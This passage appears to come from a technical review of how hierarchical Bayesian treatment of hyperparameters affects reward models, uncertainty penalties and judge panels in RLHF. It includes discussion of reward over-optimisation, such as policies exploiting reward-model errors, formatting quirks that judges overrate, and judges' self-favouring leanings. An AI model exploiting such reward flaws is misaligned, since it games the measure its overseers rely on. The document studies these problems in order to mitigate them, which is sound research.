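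Type II maximum likelihood estimates α from the same scores. With ν = 1 and S for the sum of the squared raw scores, it multiplies each raw score by 1 − n/S. This factor is too large in some data sets and too small in others. The chosen output's expected true-scale score is V · eₙ/√(1 + V), where V is the true prior variance and eₙ is the expected largest of n standard normal draws. If the estimate of V is rarely zero, the chosen output's true reward exceeds its plug-in score on average by a fraction 1/((n − 1)V) of that expected score, which is about 1% for 10 outputs and V = 9. The plug-in therefore shrinks the chosen score slightly too much on average, and replacing n with n − 1 in the factor removes this average error.

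*Valuing Winners* (2026) reaches similar conclusions about small numbers of alternatives in online experiments that compare several treatments and report the effect of the winner. It shrinks each result towards the overall mean, using a variance estimated from the data. That variance estimate is noisy when there are few treatments, and shrinkage can underrate a treatment that is far better than the rest. Averaging over α addresses the noisy estimate. The underrating comes from the thin tails of a Gaussian prior, and averaging over one shared α does little to prevent this for a single outlier when many other effects have already determined α.

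Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, argue that selection may make Bayesian estimates especially sensitive to the prior. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which they can compute without numerical integration. In simulations from a second paper with the same title (2026), ordinary shrinkage with the correct prior kept its advantage in error, bias and coverage however noisy the experiments were. With the wrong prior mean, it shrank large effects too much. Averaging over α alone would not correct this, since every value of α shrinks estimates towards the same wrong mean.

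### Scale matters under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the scale of the scores. The optimised policy is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r̂(x)/τ), so multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. If one value of α shrinks each score to 50% of its raw value and another shrinks it to 90%, the second makes the scores 1.8 times as large. When scores under the reference policy are normally distributed, the KL divergence grows with the square of this factor, so it becomes about 3.2 times as large.

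In this Gaussian case the loss from a wrong scale has a simple form. Let c₀ be the share of the raw scores that a correct posterior mean would keep, and c the share actually used. The expected true reward minus the KL penalty is then proportional to

c₀c − c²/2,

which is highest at c = c₀. It turns negative once c exceeds 2c₀. A developer who overstates the scores more than twofold therefore ends up with a worse balance of reward and divergence than the reference policy, even though the ranking of outputs is correct.

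Because the objective is linear in the reward, hierarchical Bayes uses the average share, E[1/(1 + αν) | D]. The plug-in share at α̂ may be higher or lower than this average. A developer who fixes the KL budget instead of τ avoids the problem, because the best policy within a given budget depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, which a common factor doesn't change.

### Two outputs with unequal noise

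The choice itself can change when the data measure some outputs better than others. Take an invented case in which output A has a raw score of 2 with noise variance 0.25, and B has a raw score of 4 with noise variance 4. Raw scores favour B. With prior variance V = 1/α, the posterior means are

A: 2V/(V + 0.25), and B: 4V/(V + 4).

They are equal at V = 3.5. Below that, the prior attributes enough of B's score to noise for A to win.

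Suppose the data leave three prior variances with posterior weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Prior variance | Weight | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.95 | 2.77 |
| Average | | **1.56** | 1.42 |

The most probable variance is 9, and the plug-in estimate based on it ranks B first, with a predicted value of 2.77. Averaging over the variances ranks A first. If the weights are right, B's average value is only 1.42, so a developer who chose B should expect it to fall 1.35 short of the prediction. The average loss from choosing B instead of A is much smaller, at 0.14.

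A different posterior reverses the result:

| Prior variance | Weight | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 1.95 | 2.77 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 3.45 |
| Average | | 1.82 | **2.19** |

Now the plug-in picks A, the well-measured output, while averaging picks the riskier B. The plug-in developer gets 0.22 more reward than predicted, but 0.37 less expected reward than averaging would give. Averaging is therefore not always more cautious, but it gives the higher expected reward in both cases, provided that the weights are right.

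There is a general pattern behind the reversal. In a linear reward model, a direction with curvature λ has noise variance 1/λ, and the share of the raw estimate that survives is

λ/(λ + α) = σ(log λ − log α).

Averaging this S-shaped logistic curve over a symmetric range of log α moves the share towards one half. Compared with plugging in the value at the centre of the range, averaging slightly lowers scores in directions where λ is greater than α and raises them where λ is smaller.

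The effect can be large where data are sparsest. Suppose the earlier example, in which α = 0.01 and α = 1 are equally likely and the plug-in uses α = 0.1, has a third direction with λ = 0.01 and a raw estimate of 5. Averaging raises the estimated weight there from 0.45 to 1.27. An optimiser that uses only the averaged scores would favour that direction more, although the comparisons provide almost no information about it. Averaging also widens the error bar there, but best-of-n on posterior means does not use error bars.

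### The direction an optimiser prefers

MacKay's widget example shows how averaging affects the error bars. MacKay gave results for each of the four widgets separately. The figures below are a new calculation for two combinations of widgets, using the same readings (3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8) and hyper-prior. In a reward model, the widgets would be the weights, and each combination would correspond to an output with the matching features.

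| Features | Raw score | Plug-in mean | Averaged mean | Plug-in s.d. | Averaged s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 12 | 10.67 | 10.56 | 1.89 | 2.13 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The first set of features points almost exactly along the estimated weights. Shrinkage with the single best α lowers its score by 1.33, and averaging over α lowers it by only another 0.12, so using the single best α makes 92% of the correction to the mean.

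Averaging has a larger effect on the standard deviation, which rises by 13%, from 1.89 to 2.13. The mean of the variances is 3.52, slightly below the plug-in variance of 3.56, but the variance of the means adds 1.03. MacKay's correction to the plug-in gives a standard deviation of 2.08, close to the averaged value. For the second set of features, the raw scores cancel, so the predicted score is zero at every α and the variance of the means is also zero.

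An optimiser that maximises the score favours the first kind of output. Among feature vectors of a given length, the one parallel to the estimated weights scores highest, and the plug-in is overconfident in that direction. Individual outputs are rarely so closely aligned with the weights. If features vary independently and equally in thousands of directions, even the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has a feature vector that is mostly perpendicular to them.

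When a developer averages over many outputs, however, the sideways components cancel. With normally distributed features of this kind, the average features of best-of-100 selections lie 2.5 units along the estimated weights, with no sideways component. The plug-in therefore understates uncertainty about the policy's average reward more than it understates uncertainty about the reward of a typical single output.

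More weights do not remove this error. Suppose the data measure all the weights equally well, so that a share b of each raw estimate survives. When there are many weights, the ratio of the averaged variance to the plug-in variance along the estimated weights approaches

1 + 2(1 − b)/b.

This is 1.02 at b = 0.99, 1.25 at b = 0.89 and 3 at b = 0.5. Extra weights make α more certain, but they also lengthen the estimated weight vector, and the two effects cancel. Better data on each weight does help.

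The error still becomes small relative to the score. With 1,000 weights and b = 0.5, the score per unit along the estimated weights is about 22, while the standard deviation is 0.7 with the plug-in estimate and 1.2 with averaging. A developer who only ranks outputs would get the same ranking either way, because averaging multiplies every estimated weight by the same factor. The wider error bar affects selection only if the developer includes the uncertainty in the score.

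### Bayesian optimisation as a test

Researchers have compared the two treatments under active optimisation in the field of Bayesian optimisation, which seeks the best value of a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, such as the mass of a vehicle design that has to meet safety constraints. A Gaussian process fitted to the evaluations so far predicts the function elsewhere. An acquisition function uses these predictions to score how useful it would be to evaluate each point. The optimiser evaluates the point with the highest score, refits the Gaussian process with the result, and repeats.

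Bayesian optimisation queries the true function at every step. If the model overrates a point, the optimiser wastes one evaluation and the next fit corrects the mistake. Optimisation against a fixed reward model has no such correction, so success in Bayesian optimisation does not show that a method resists over-optimisation. The two settings are more similar when a developer keeps collecting human comparisons on the optimised policy's outputs.

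De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2021), in *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?*, ran the most direct comparison of plug-in and averaged hyperparameters. They observe that most earlier work that averaged over hyperparameters did so on principle, without testing whether it helped. Their 15 test problems had 2 to 10 inputs and four levels of noise, up to 20% of the function's range. They repeated each 200-evaluation run 51 times from different starting points. The plug-in method used the most probable hyperparameters under weak hyper-priors, and the averaging method drew 256 samples from the hyperparameter posterior.

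They also varied the acquisition function. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a point would beat the best value so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted value, so it favours uncertain points.

| Acquisition function | Length-scales in the kernel | Averaging compared with the plug-in |
|---|---|---|
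| Expected improvement | One per input | Almost always better |
| Expected improvement | One for all inputs | Neither consistently better |
| UCB | Either | Almost always worse |

The first two rows fit the theory. With a single length-scale, the kernel and noise have only three hyperparameters, and a few dozen evaluations determine them. With one length-scale per input, many settings explain the data about equally well, but the plug-in estimate uses only one of them. A reward model with a single α resembles the first case, and one with a separate α for each group of weights is closer to the second. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds that point estimates are least reliable early in a search, when data are scarce.

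UCB did worse because it explored too much. De Ath and colleagues found that averaging substantially increased the distance between its successive evaluations. Their version of UCB was already prone to over-exploration, since its weight on uncertainty grows with the number of evaluations. With expected improvement, averaging made practically no difference to these distances on noiseless problems and increased them mainly on noisy problems with many inputs.

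On at least one problem, a less accurate average over hyperparameters gave a better result. De Ath and colleagues also tried two faster methods that replace the hyperparameter posterior with a Gaussian. These usually did worse than sampling. But on a 10-input function with many local optima, using expected improvement and one length-scale, their median distances from the true optimum were 3.1 and 3.5, compared with 14.0 for sampling and 12.4 for the plug-in. An approximation error can by chance push the search in a useful direction.

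### Averaging decisions or averaging predictions

De Ath and colleagues computed the acquisition function at each sampled setting and averaged the results. *Work While They Sleep* (2026), a paper on the cost of fully Bayesian search, states that this equals using the averaged prediction only if the acquisition function is linear in the predictive distribution. Expected improvement is linear because it is an expectation. UCB is not linear, because the standard deviation of a mixture is not the average of the separate standard deviations.

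In the thinly covered direction from the earlier example, with λ = 0.1, the standard deviations at the two values of α average 1.98, compared with 2.24 for the plug-in and 3.03 for the mixture. Averaging the two UCB scores would therefore give this direction a smaller uncertainty bonus than the plug-in does, although the mixture's prediction is more uncertain. The full mixture's bonus is never smaller than the average of the separate bonuses, so UCB would probably have explored even more if De Ath and colleagues had used the mixture.

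### Later tests in higher dimensions

Averaging has less support on larger problems. In *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on eleven benchmarks with 30 to 388 inputs, using one length-scale per input and ten runs per method. Averaging improved the results on several tasks, but they call the gain marginal. On a task with 180 inputs, each step took 575 seconds with averaging, 14 seconds with type II maximum likelihood, and 10 seconds with the most probable values under a hyper-prior.

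They used UCB with a fixed, moderate weight on uncertainty and kept only 16 posterior samples at each step to represent as many as 388 length-scales. This use of UCB may explain why averaging did not hurt their results, although it had hurt those of De Ath and colleagues. The small number of samples made the average rough, so the comparison is better evidence about the benefit of a practical approximation than about exact hierarchical Bayes.

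The choice of hyper-prior and starting values mattered more than averaging. A widely used default concentrates the length-scales around 0.5. With hundreds of inputs, almost all pairs of points are so far apart relative to the length-scale that the gradients vanish and the fit cannot improve. Xu and colleagues found that this hyper-prior made the search much worse on many tasks. With one common kernel, starting the length-scales at the square root of the number of inputs restored performance to nearly the best level without averaging.

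Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, offer indirect support for the same view, although they did not test averaging. They trace the weakness of type II maximum likelihood to small data sets, searches that stop at poor local optima, and evidence maximisation within one kernel, which does not reveal when that kernel is wrong. Averaging addresses the first problem, and good sampling may help with the second. They also found that careful optimisation, with hyperparameters on a logarithmic scale and within sensible bounds, can produce Gaussian processes that predict better than TabPFN, a neural network trained on many synthetic data sets to approximate Bayesian predictions directly.

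Xu and colleagues report a clear advantage for averaging in one comparison. SaasBO, a method that puts a horseshoe prior on the length-scales so that it can ignore most inputs, often performed much worse with the most probable hyperparameters than with samples from their posterior. The peak of a horseshoe prior is a poor guide to where most of its probability lies. A developer who gives each feature of a reward model its own α under such a prior would have the same reason to sample.

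## What happens when uncertainty is penalised

Averaging over α widens the error bars, but this makes no difference to an optimiser that maximises expected reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two actions, where the first has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Both reinforcement learning from human feedback and Direct Preference Optimization favour the first action because they treat the estimate as exact.

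That choice is right on average if the posterior is correct, so a developer needs a further reason to penalise uncertainty. They may doubt the prior, or think the harm from a very bad output outweighs the benefit from a very good one. Either reason can justify a pessimistic reward, which is a predicted reward lowered according to how uncertain the prediction is.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

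Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a reward by imagining an adversary. Let p be the posterior distribution of one output's reward r. The adversary may replace p with any distribution q, but pays β for each nat of divergence from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over q: E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p).

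To find the minimum, define q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Substituting q* into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_q[r] + β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · KL(q ‖ q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at q = q*, and

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This never exceeds the mean. A smaller β makes it cheaper for the adversary to move away from p, which lowers the result. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

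r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Three rules that developers already use with ensembles of reward models follow from this formula:

- The mean rule scores an output by the ensemble's average. It is the limit as β goes to infinity.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble. It is the limit as β goes to zero.
- The variance penalty scores an output at μ − κσ², with a coefficient κ that the developer chooses. It is exact for a Gaussian posterior with κ = 1/(2β).

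Suppose eight of ten reward models give an output 3 points and two give it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Variance penalty with κ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate much about a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative standard error of about 71%.

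### A Bayesian derivation with the opposite sign

A Bayesian treatment of the reward does not by itself produce caution. Hahami and colleagues also start from a common interpretation of reinforcement learning as inference, in which the reference policy π₀ is the prior and e^(r/β) is the likelihood that an output is optimal. Integrating over the unknown reward gives a policy proportional to π₀ · E[e^(r/β)], so the effective reward is

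β log E[exp(r/β)],

which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian. Uncertainty now raises the score. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, an output scores −1 under the pessimistic formula, 1 under expected reward and 3 under this one.

The optimistic formula averages exponentials of the reward, so the largest possible rewards dominate the average. A developer who averages the reward itself over α and then maximises this expected reward avoids the problem. A developer who trains one policy for each α and mixes the policies before normalising them would get the optimistic formula.

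### Heavy tails and infinite penalties

Hahami and colleagues do not discuss hyper-priors, but their formula has an awkward consequence for hierarchical Bayes. The derivation here is new. Take a direction that no comparison covers, and an output with feature value g in that direction, so that r = g·w. For a given α, the reward is Gaussian with mean zero and variance g²/α. Averaging over α gives

E[exp(−r/β)] = ∫ exp(g²/(2αβ²)) · p(α | D) dα.

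With a Gamma hyper-prior, p(α | D) behaves like a power of α near zero. The exponential factor grows faster than any power of 1/α, so the integral is infinite and the pessimistic reward is minus infinity for every β and any nonzero g. Equivalently, the Student-t tails derived earlier are too heavy for the exponential to have a finite expectation under the averaged posterior. More data do not make the integral finite, because each direction that the comparisons cover multiplies p(α | D) near zero by about √α, which is still a power of α.

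With Gaussian noise, the expectation stays finite in thinly covered directions because their variance cannot exceed g²/λ. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood, it can be infinite. Suppose a model has a single feature with weight w, and raters always preferred the output with more of that feature. Let S be the sum, over all comparisons, of the difference in the feature between the winner and the loser. As w becomes very negative, the likelihood falls as e^(−S|w|), while exp(−r/β) grows as e^(g|w|/β), so the expectation is infinite if g/β exceeds S. Forty comparisons with an average difference of 0.5 give S = 20, so at β = 0.1 every output with g above 2 has a pessimistic reward of minus infinity. A fixed α would keep all of these rewards finite.

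The same divergence is well known in economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) modelled consumption growth as normal with an unknown standard deviation. Averaging over it again gives a Student-t, so the expected value of one more unit of future consumption becomes infinite, however many observations there are. The integral is the one above, with the strength of risk aversion in place of 1/β. Weitzman credits the first example to Geweke, who in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) calls the existence of expected utility fragile under changes in distributions or prior information.

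Kwa and colleagues measured mostly light tails in the scores of open reward models. This is not reassuring here, because those tails describe how scores vary across texts, not the uncertainty about one score.

### Three ways to keep the penalty finite

One remedy is a hyper-prior that excludes very small values of α. Making them merely unlikely may not be enough. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, points out that a maximum-entropy argument favours an exponential prior on the scale, which makes the tails fall faster than any power. With Gaussian weights, the reward's tails would still fall only as about exp(−c·|r|^(2/3)), where c is a constant, so the pessimistic reward would remain minus infinity. An exponential hyper-prior on the variance 1/α, with mean m, keeps the pessimistic reward finite only for outputs with g² below 2β²/m.

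The other two remedies change the penalty. One is a variance penalty, which needs only a finite variance. The other is a quantile rule, which scores an output at a fixed percentile of its posterior, such as the fifth, and that percentile always exists. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules for heavy tails, including the average over the worst few per cent of cases.

The table compares the remedies for a zero-mean output in an uncovered direction. It sets β = 1 and the best α to 1, so the plug-in standard deviation is 1, and treats p(α | D) as a Gamma distribution with shape γ/2. Each entry is how much the rule lowers the score.

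| Rule | α fixed at 1 | Averaged, γ = 3 | Averaged, γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, any α allowed | 0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Exact formula, α at least 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| Exact formula, α at least 0.01 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Exact formula, α at least 0.001 | 0.50 | 484 | 347 |
| Variance penalty, κ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Fifth percentile | 1.64 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

A lower limit on α removes the infinity, but the limit may then determine the answer. At γ = 50, lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the penalty from 0.53 to 347, although values of α below 0.001 have a posterior probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁵ without a limit. Weitzman similarly warned that bounds and truncations replace infinity with a large number that depends on the bound. A limit is defensible only if the developer has a real reason for it, such as knowing how large rewards can be.

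Sampling hides the problem, because averaging exp(−r/β) over rewards drawn from the posterior always gives a finite answer. But that answer depends on the number of draws. In the γ = 3 case, it lowers the score by roughly 13 with 10,000 draws and roughly 90 with a million, because the lowest draw dominates the average.

The variance penalty is easier to compute and far more stable, but it becomes infinite in an uncovered direction when γ is 2 or less. As the ensemble example showed, it can also score an output below every plausible reward. A quantile cannot do that, and it still works when γ is very small. However, it ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the chosen percentile are. It also needs many posterior samples, since five reward models are too few to estimate a fifth percentile. A quantile is the safest of the three for a developer who has few comparisons and averages over α.

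Millner similarly judges that objections to the utility function, rather than to heavy-tailed probabilities, settled the economic debate, because they forced economists to ask how much weight a catastrophe should carry. For a reward model, the equivalent decision is what form and strength the penalty should have.

### When changing the coefficient is enough

A wider error bar is not always useful. If the plug-in understates every standard deviation by the same factor f, the correct variance penalty is κf²σ², where σ² is the plug-in variance. A developer can get exactly the same scores by multiplying κ by f², without averaging over the hyperparameters. A developer who chooses κ by testing several values may make this correction without knowing that the error bars were wrong.

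Averaging can therefore improve on a tuned plug-in only if it widens some error bars more than others. It does this in the earlier example where α = 0.01 and α = 1 are equally probable and the plug-in uses 0.1. Take two outputs:

- Output A has a score of 2.5 that comes from the thinly covered direction, with λ = 0.1. Its plug-in variance is 5, and its averaged variance is 9.2.
- Output B has a score of about 2.6 that comes from well-covered features. It also has a feature in a direction no comparison covers, which adds nothing to its score but gives it a plug-in variance of about 5. Its averaged variance is about 25.

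Under the plug-in, B beats A at every κ because the penalty lowers both by the same amount. With averaged variances and κ = 0.1, A falls to 1.6 and B to about 0.1, so A ranks higher. The directional differences in the previous section have the same kind of effect, but they are much smaller.

This is the best case for combining hierarchical Bayes with a penalty, but it depends on the hyper-prior. B's large variance comes almost entirely from the possibility that α is 0.01. If the smaller value of α were 0.03 instead, B's averaged variance would fall to about 9. The ranking also depends on the assumption that one prior describes every direction.

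### Who sets the coefficient

The evidence p(D | α) does not depend on β or κ, so neither type II maximum likelihood nor hierarchical Bayes can determine the coefficient on the uncertainty penalty. Developers can use preference data to estimate how uncertain a score is, but the data don't determine how much reward to give up to avoid that uncertainty.

Hahami and colleagues propose setting β equal to τ, the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, by default. This gives κ = 1/(2τ) and leaves nothing to tune. They accept that the two need not be equal, since τ limits how far the policy moves and β reflects distrust of the reward model. The default can also penalise uncertainty severely. At τ = 0.1, κ is 5, so an output with a variance of 5 loses 25 points.

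The default makes accurate error bars more valuable. With a free κ, tuning can absorb an error that affects all the standard deviations equally, and Hahami and colleagues suspect this partly explains why variance penalties work in practice. With κ tied to τ, the same error changes the scores directly, so even a uniform correction from averaging over α would matter. They recommend training on graded preferences, because ordinary labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference in the same way.

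*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses two penalty coefficients, one for disagreement among models and one for disagreement among raters. This lets a developer treat missing data and divided opinion differently, but the preference comparisons determine neither coefficient, so the developer must choose two values instead of one.

Theory also does not settle whether to penalise uncertainty. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied how to choose among a finite set of options using data fixed in advance. They considered rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, subtract one (pessimism), or ignore uncertainty. All of these rules are minimax optimal, so comparing worst cases does not favour any of them. Xiao and colleagues could justify pessimism only by adopting another criterion,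 which accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value in each problem.

Too much caution has a cost that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the posterior is correct, and that posterior means and variances vary independently across outputs, roughly as normal distributions with standard deviations s_m and s_v. Best-of-n with a variance penalty then keeps a fraction

1 / √(1 + (κ·s_v/s_m)²)

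of the gain it would have without the penalty. If the penalty varies as much across outputs as the means do, the developer keeps 71% of the gain. If it varies three times as much, they keep 32%, and the selection mostly favours familiar outputs over good ones.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows how much penalising uncertainty can help in practice, and how strongly the best coefficient depends on the task. Its method, called caution, estimates uncertainty without a posterior or an ensemble. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those the second network trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward. The name contrasts with curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which add a similar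 error to the reward to encourage exploration.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained the error predictor only on answers to grade-school mathematics questions (GSM8K). They tested it on new questions of the same kind, harder mathematics (MATH-500), and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

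| Benchmark | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the over-optimisation on GSM8K, but only when it used the reward model's own features. A version that instead predicted the output of a random network reached at most 74.9% at n = 512. Predictors that fitted the features more closely tended to do slightly worse, perhaps because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well.

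Some of the gain may come from formatting. In the examples Yu and colleagues show, long, wrong answers that left out the required final line scored higher under the reward model alone, and adding the penalty shifted the preference to answers in the expected format. Their proof that caution beats ordinary best-of-n assumes that the reward model is exactly right along familiar directions and that the true reward depends only on those directions, so unfamiliar features can only mislead. The proof also requires a penalty coefficient at least as large as the reward model's error in the unfamiliar directions, and a developer would not know that error.

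On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score. Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% at a share of 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% when they used the penalty alone. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone beat the combination, so including the reward model's score made the results worse. The best share was highest where the reward model was least reliable. They could see this only because they had the correct answers.

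## When few raters or judges inform a hyperparameter

Averaging over a hyperparameter should differ most from plugging in one value when only a few groups provide information about it. The variance between judges, whether human raters or AI models, is a common example. A developer may have thousands of scores, but if they come from five judges, there are only five judge effects from which to estimate that variance.

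### Partial pooling

Suppose judge j gives output i the score

s_ij = q_i + b_j + ε_ij, with b_j ~ N(0, τ²).

Here q_i is the output's quality, ε_ij is noise, and b_j is the judge effect, which measures how much more lenient judge j is than judges in general. In this section τ² is the variance between judges and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Its inverse plays the same role for judge effects as α does for weights.

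Let y_j be judge j's measured offset, meaning the judge's average score minus the panel's average on the same outputs, and let V be its sampling variance. For a given τ², the estimated judge effect is

b̂_j = ω · y_j, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

The model pulls each judge's estimate towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. At ω = 0 it treats all judges as identical, and at ω = 1 it uses each judge's estimated offset unchanged. A judge with few scores has a large V, so the model pulls that judge's estimate further towards the average.

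### Five judges with similar offsets

Take an invented panel whose offsets, in log-odds units (logits), are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.25. The log evidence for τ² is

log p(y | τ²) = −(5/2) log(τ² + V) − Σⱼ yⱼ² / (2(τ² + V)) + constant.

Without any constraint, the marginal likelihood would peak where τ² + V equals the mean squared offset, 0.24/5 = 0.048. But V alone is 0.25² = 0.0625, and a variance cannot be negative, so type II maximum likelihood sets τ² to zero. Dividing by 4 instead of 5, to allow for the estimated panel average, gives 0.06, which is still below V, so the estimate remains zero. Scott and Berger found the same kind of boundary estimate in variable selection. The fitted model then treats the five judges as identical and includes no uncertainty about that conclusion.

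The data hardly justify such confidence. The evidence at τ = 0.1 is 90% of its value at zero, and at τ = 0.2 it is 61%. Averaging over τ gives these values weight, as the table shows for several hyper-priors. The last two columns are for the first judge, whose offset is 0.3.

| Treatment | Mean of τ | Chance that τ exceeds 0.2 | Share of offset kept | Judge effect (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
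| Type II maximum likelihood | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 ± 0 |
| Half-normal on τ, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 3% | 10% | 0.03 ± 0.08 |
| Half-normal on τ, scale 0.5 | 0.16 | 30% | 27% | 0.08 ± 0.15 |
| Half-Cauchy on τ, scale 1 | 0.17 | 33% | 29% | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Half-Cauchy on τ², scale 1 | 0.31 | 67% | 51% | 0.15 ± 0.19 |

A τ estimate of zero is weak evidence that judges agree. With five judges and these standard errors, it occurs 58% of the time if the judges are identical, but also 31% of the time if τ is 0.2. With 100 judges, it occurs less than 0.1% of the time if τ is 0.2.

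Collecting more scores from the same judges solves only part of the problem. If each standard error were 0.05, the same offsets would give τ = 0.21 instead of zero. But with five judges, log τ² would still have a standard deviation of about √(2/5), or 0.63, so τ² would be uncertain by a factor of 1.9 in either direction.

Averaging also has a weakness when there are few raters or judges, because the result depends heavily on the hyper-prior. The last two rows use the same distribution, first for the standard deviation τ and then for the variance. Using it for the variance gives τ a density of zero at τ = 0, which raises the estimate and nearly doubles the share of the offset that remains after shrinkage.

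Results from other panels can help set the prior's scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, found that its five judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits. The range of five normal draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so τ was probably near 0.5. A half-normal prior with scale 0.1 would be far too narrow for a similar panel.

### Leanings that a policy can exploit

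If a single judge scores every output, a constant offset does no harm to optimisation, because it adds the same amount to each score. A policy can only exploit a judge's preferences if they vary with the output. The model therefore needs another term:

s_ij = q_i + b_j + d_j · h_i + ε_ij,

where h_i is some feature, such as the amount of list formatting, and d_j is judge j's leaning towards it.

Real judges can differ by more than a constant offset. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and grade the answers from 1 to 10. The judge based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored Gemini's answers 0.66 points lower than the Claude judge did, but scored its own model's answers 2.03 points higher. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one judge at random to do all the grading, the top-ranked model differed from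 the full panel's choice in 51% of draws. Rotating the judges across answers reduced this to 20% with the same number of judge calls.

Suppose the five numbers in the earlier example are leanings per unit of h, and a developer trains a policy against the first judge. Training raises this judge's score by 1 point and h by 3 units. With the variance between judges set to zero, the expected gain in quality is the full point. With a half-normal hyper-prior of scale 0.5, the judge's own leaning accounts for an expected 0.25 of the gain, which leaves 0.75 for quality, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With a scale of 0.1, the expected gain in quality is 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

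An uncertainty penalty cannot repair the plug-in estimate, because the plug-in variance from the judge's leaning is exactly zero and remains zero when multiplied by any coefficient κ. A larger κ can often make up for error bars that are narrow but not zero. Averaging over the hyperparameter gives a variance that grows with the square of the change in h, so a penalty would increasingly discourage the policy from pursuing that feature.

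The hyper-prior also affects the penalty. For a judge outside the panel, the exact pessimistic reward is minus infinity under a half-Cauchy, because of its heavy tail, but finite under a half-normal if β is large enough.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much these leanings limit a single judge. The study split 350,000 judgements into components, including σ_s², the real variance between systems, and σ_sj², the variance from judges favouring particular systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, the share of the variance in systems' scores that reflects real differences approaches

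σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

Adding more questions cannot raise this ceiling. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 for the six current judges. If a developer's estimate of σ_sj² falls to zero, the formula returns 1, so one judge appears to be enough.

Pairwise comparisons did much better in Anand's tests, with a ceiling of 0.986 on 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The better performance is encouraging for reward models fitted to comparisons. Policies trained directly on a judge's absolute scores are at greater risk.

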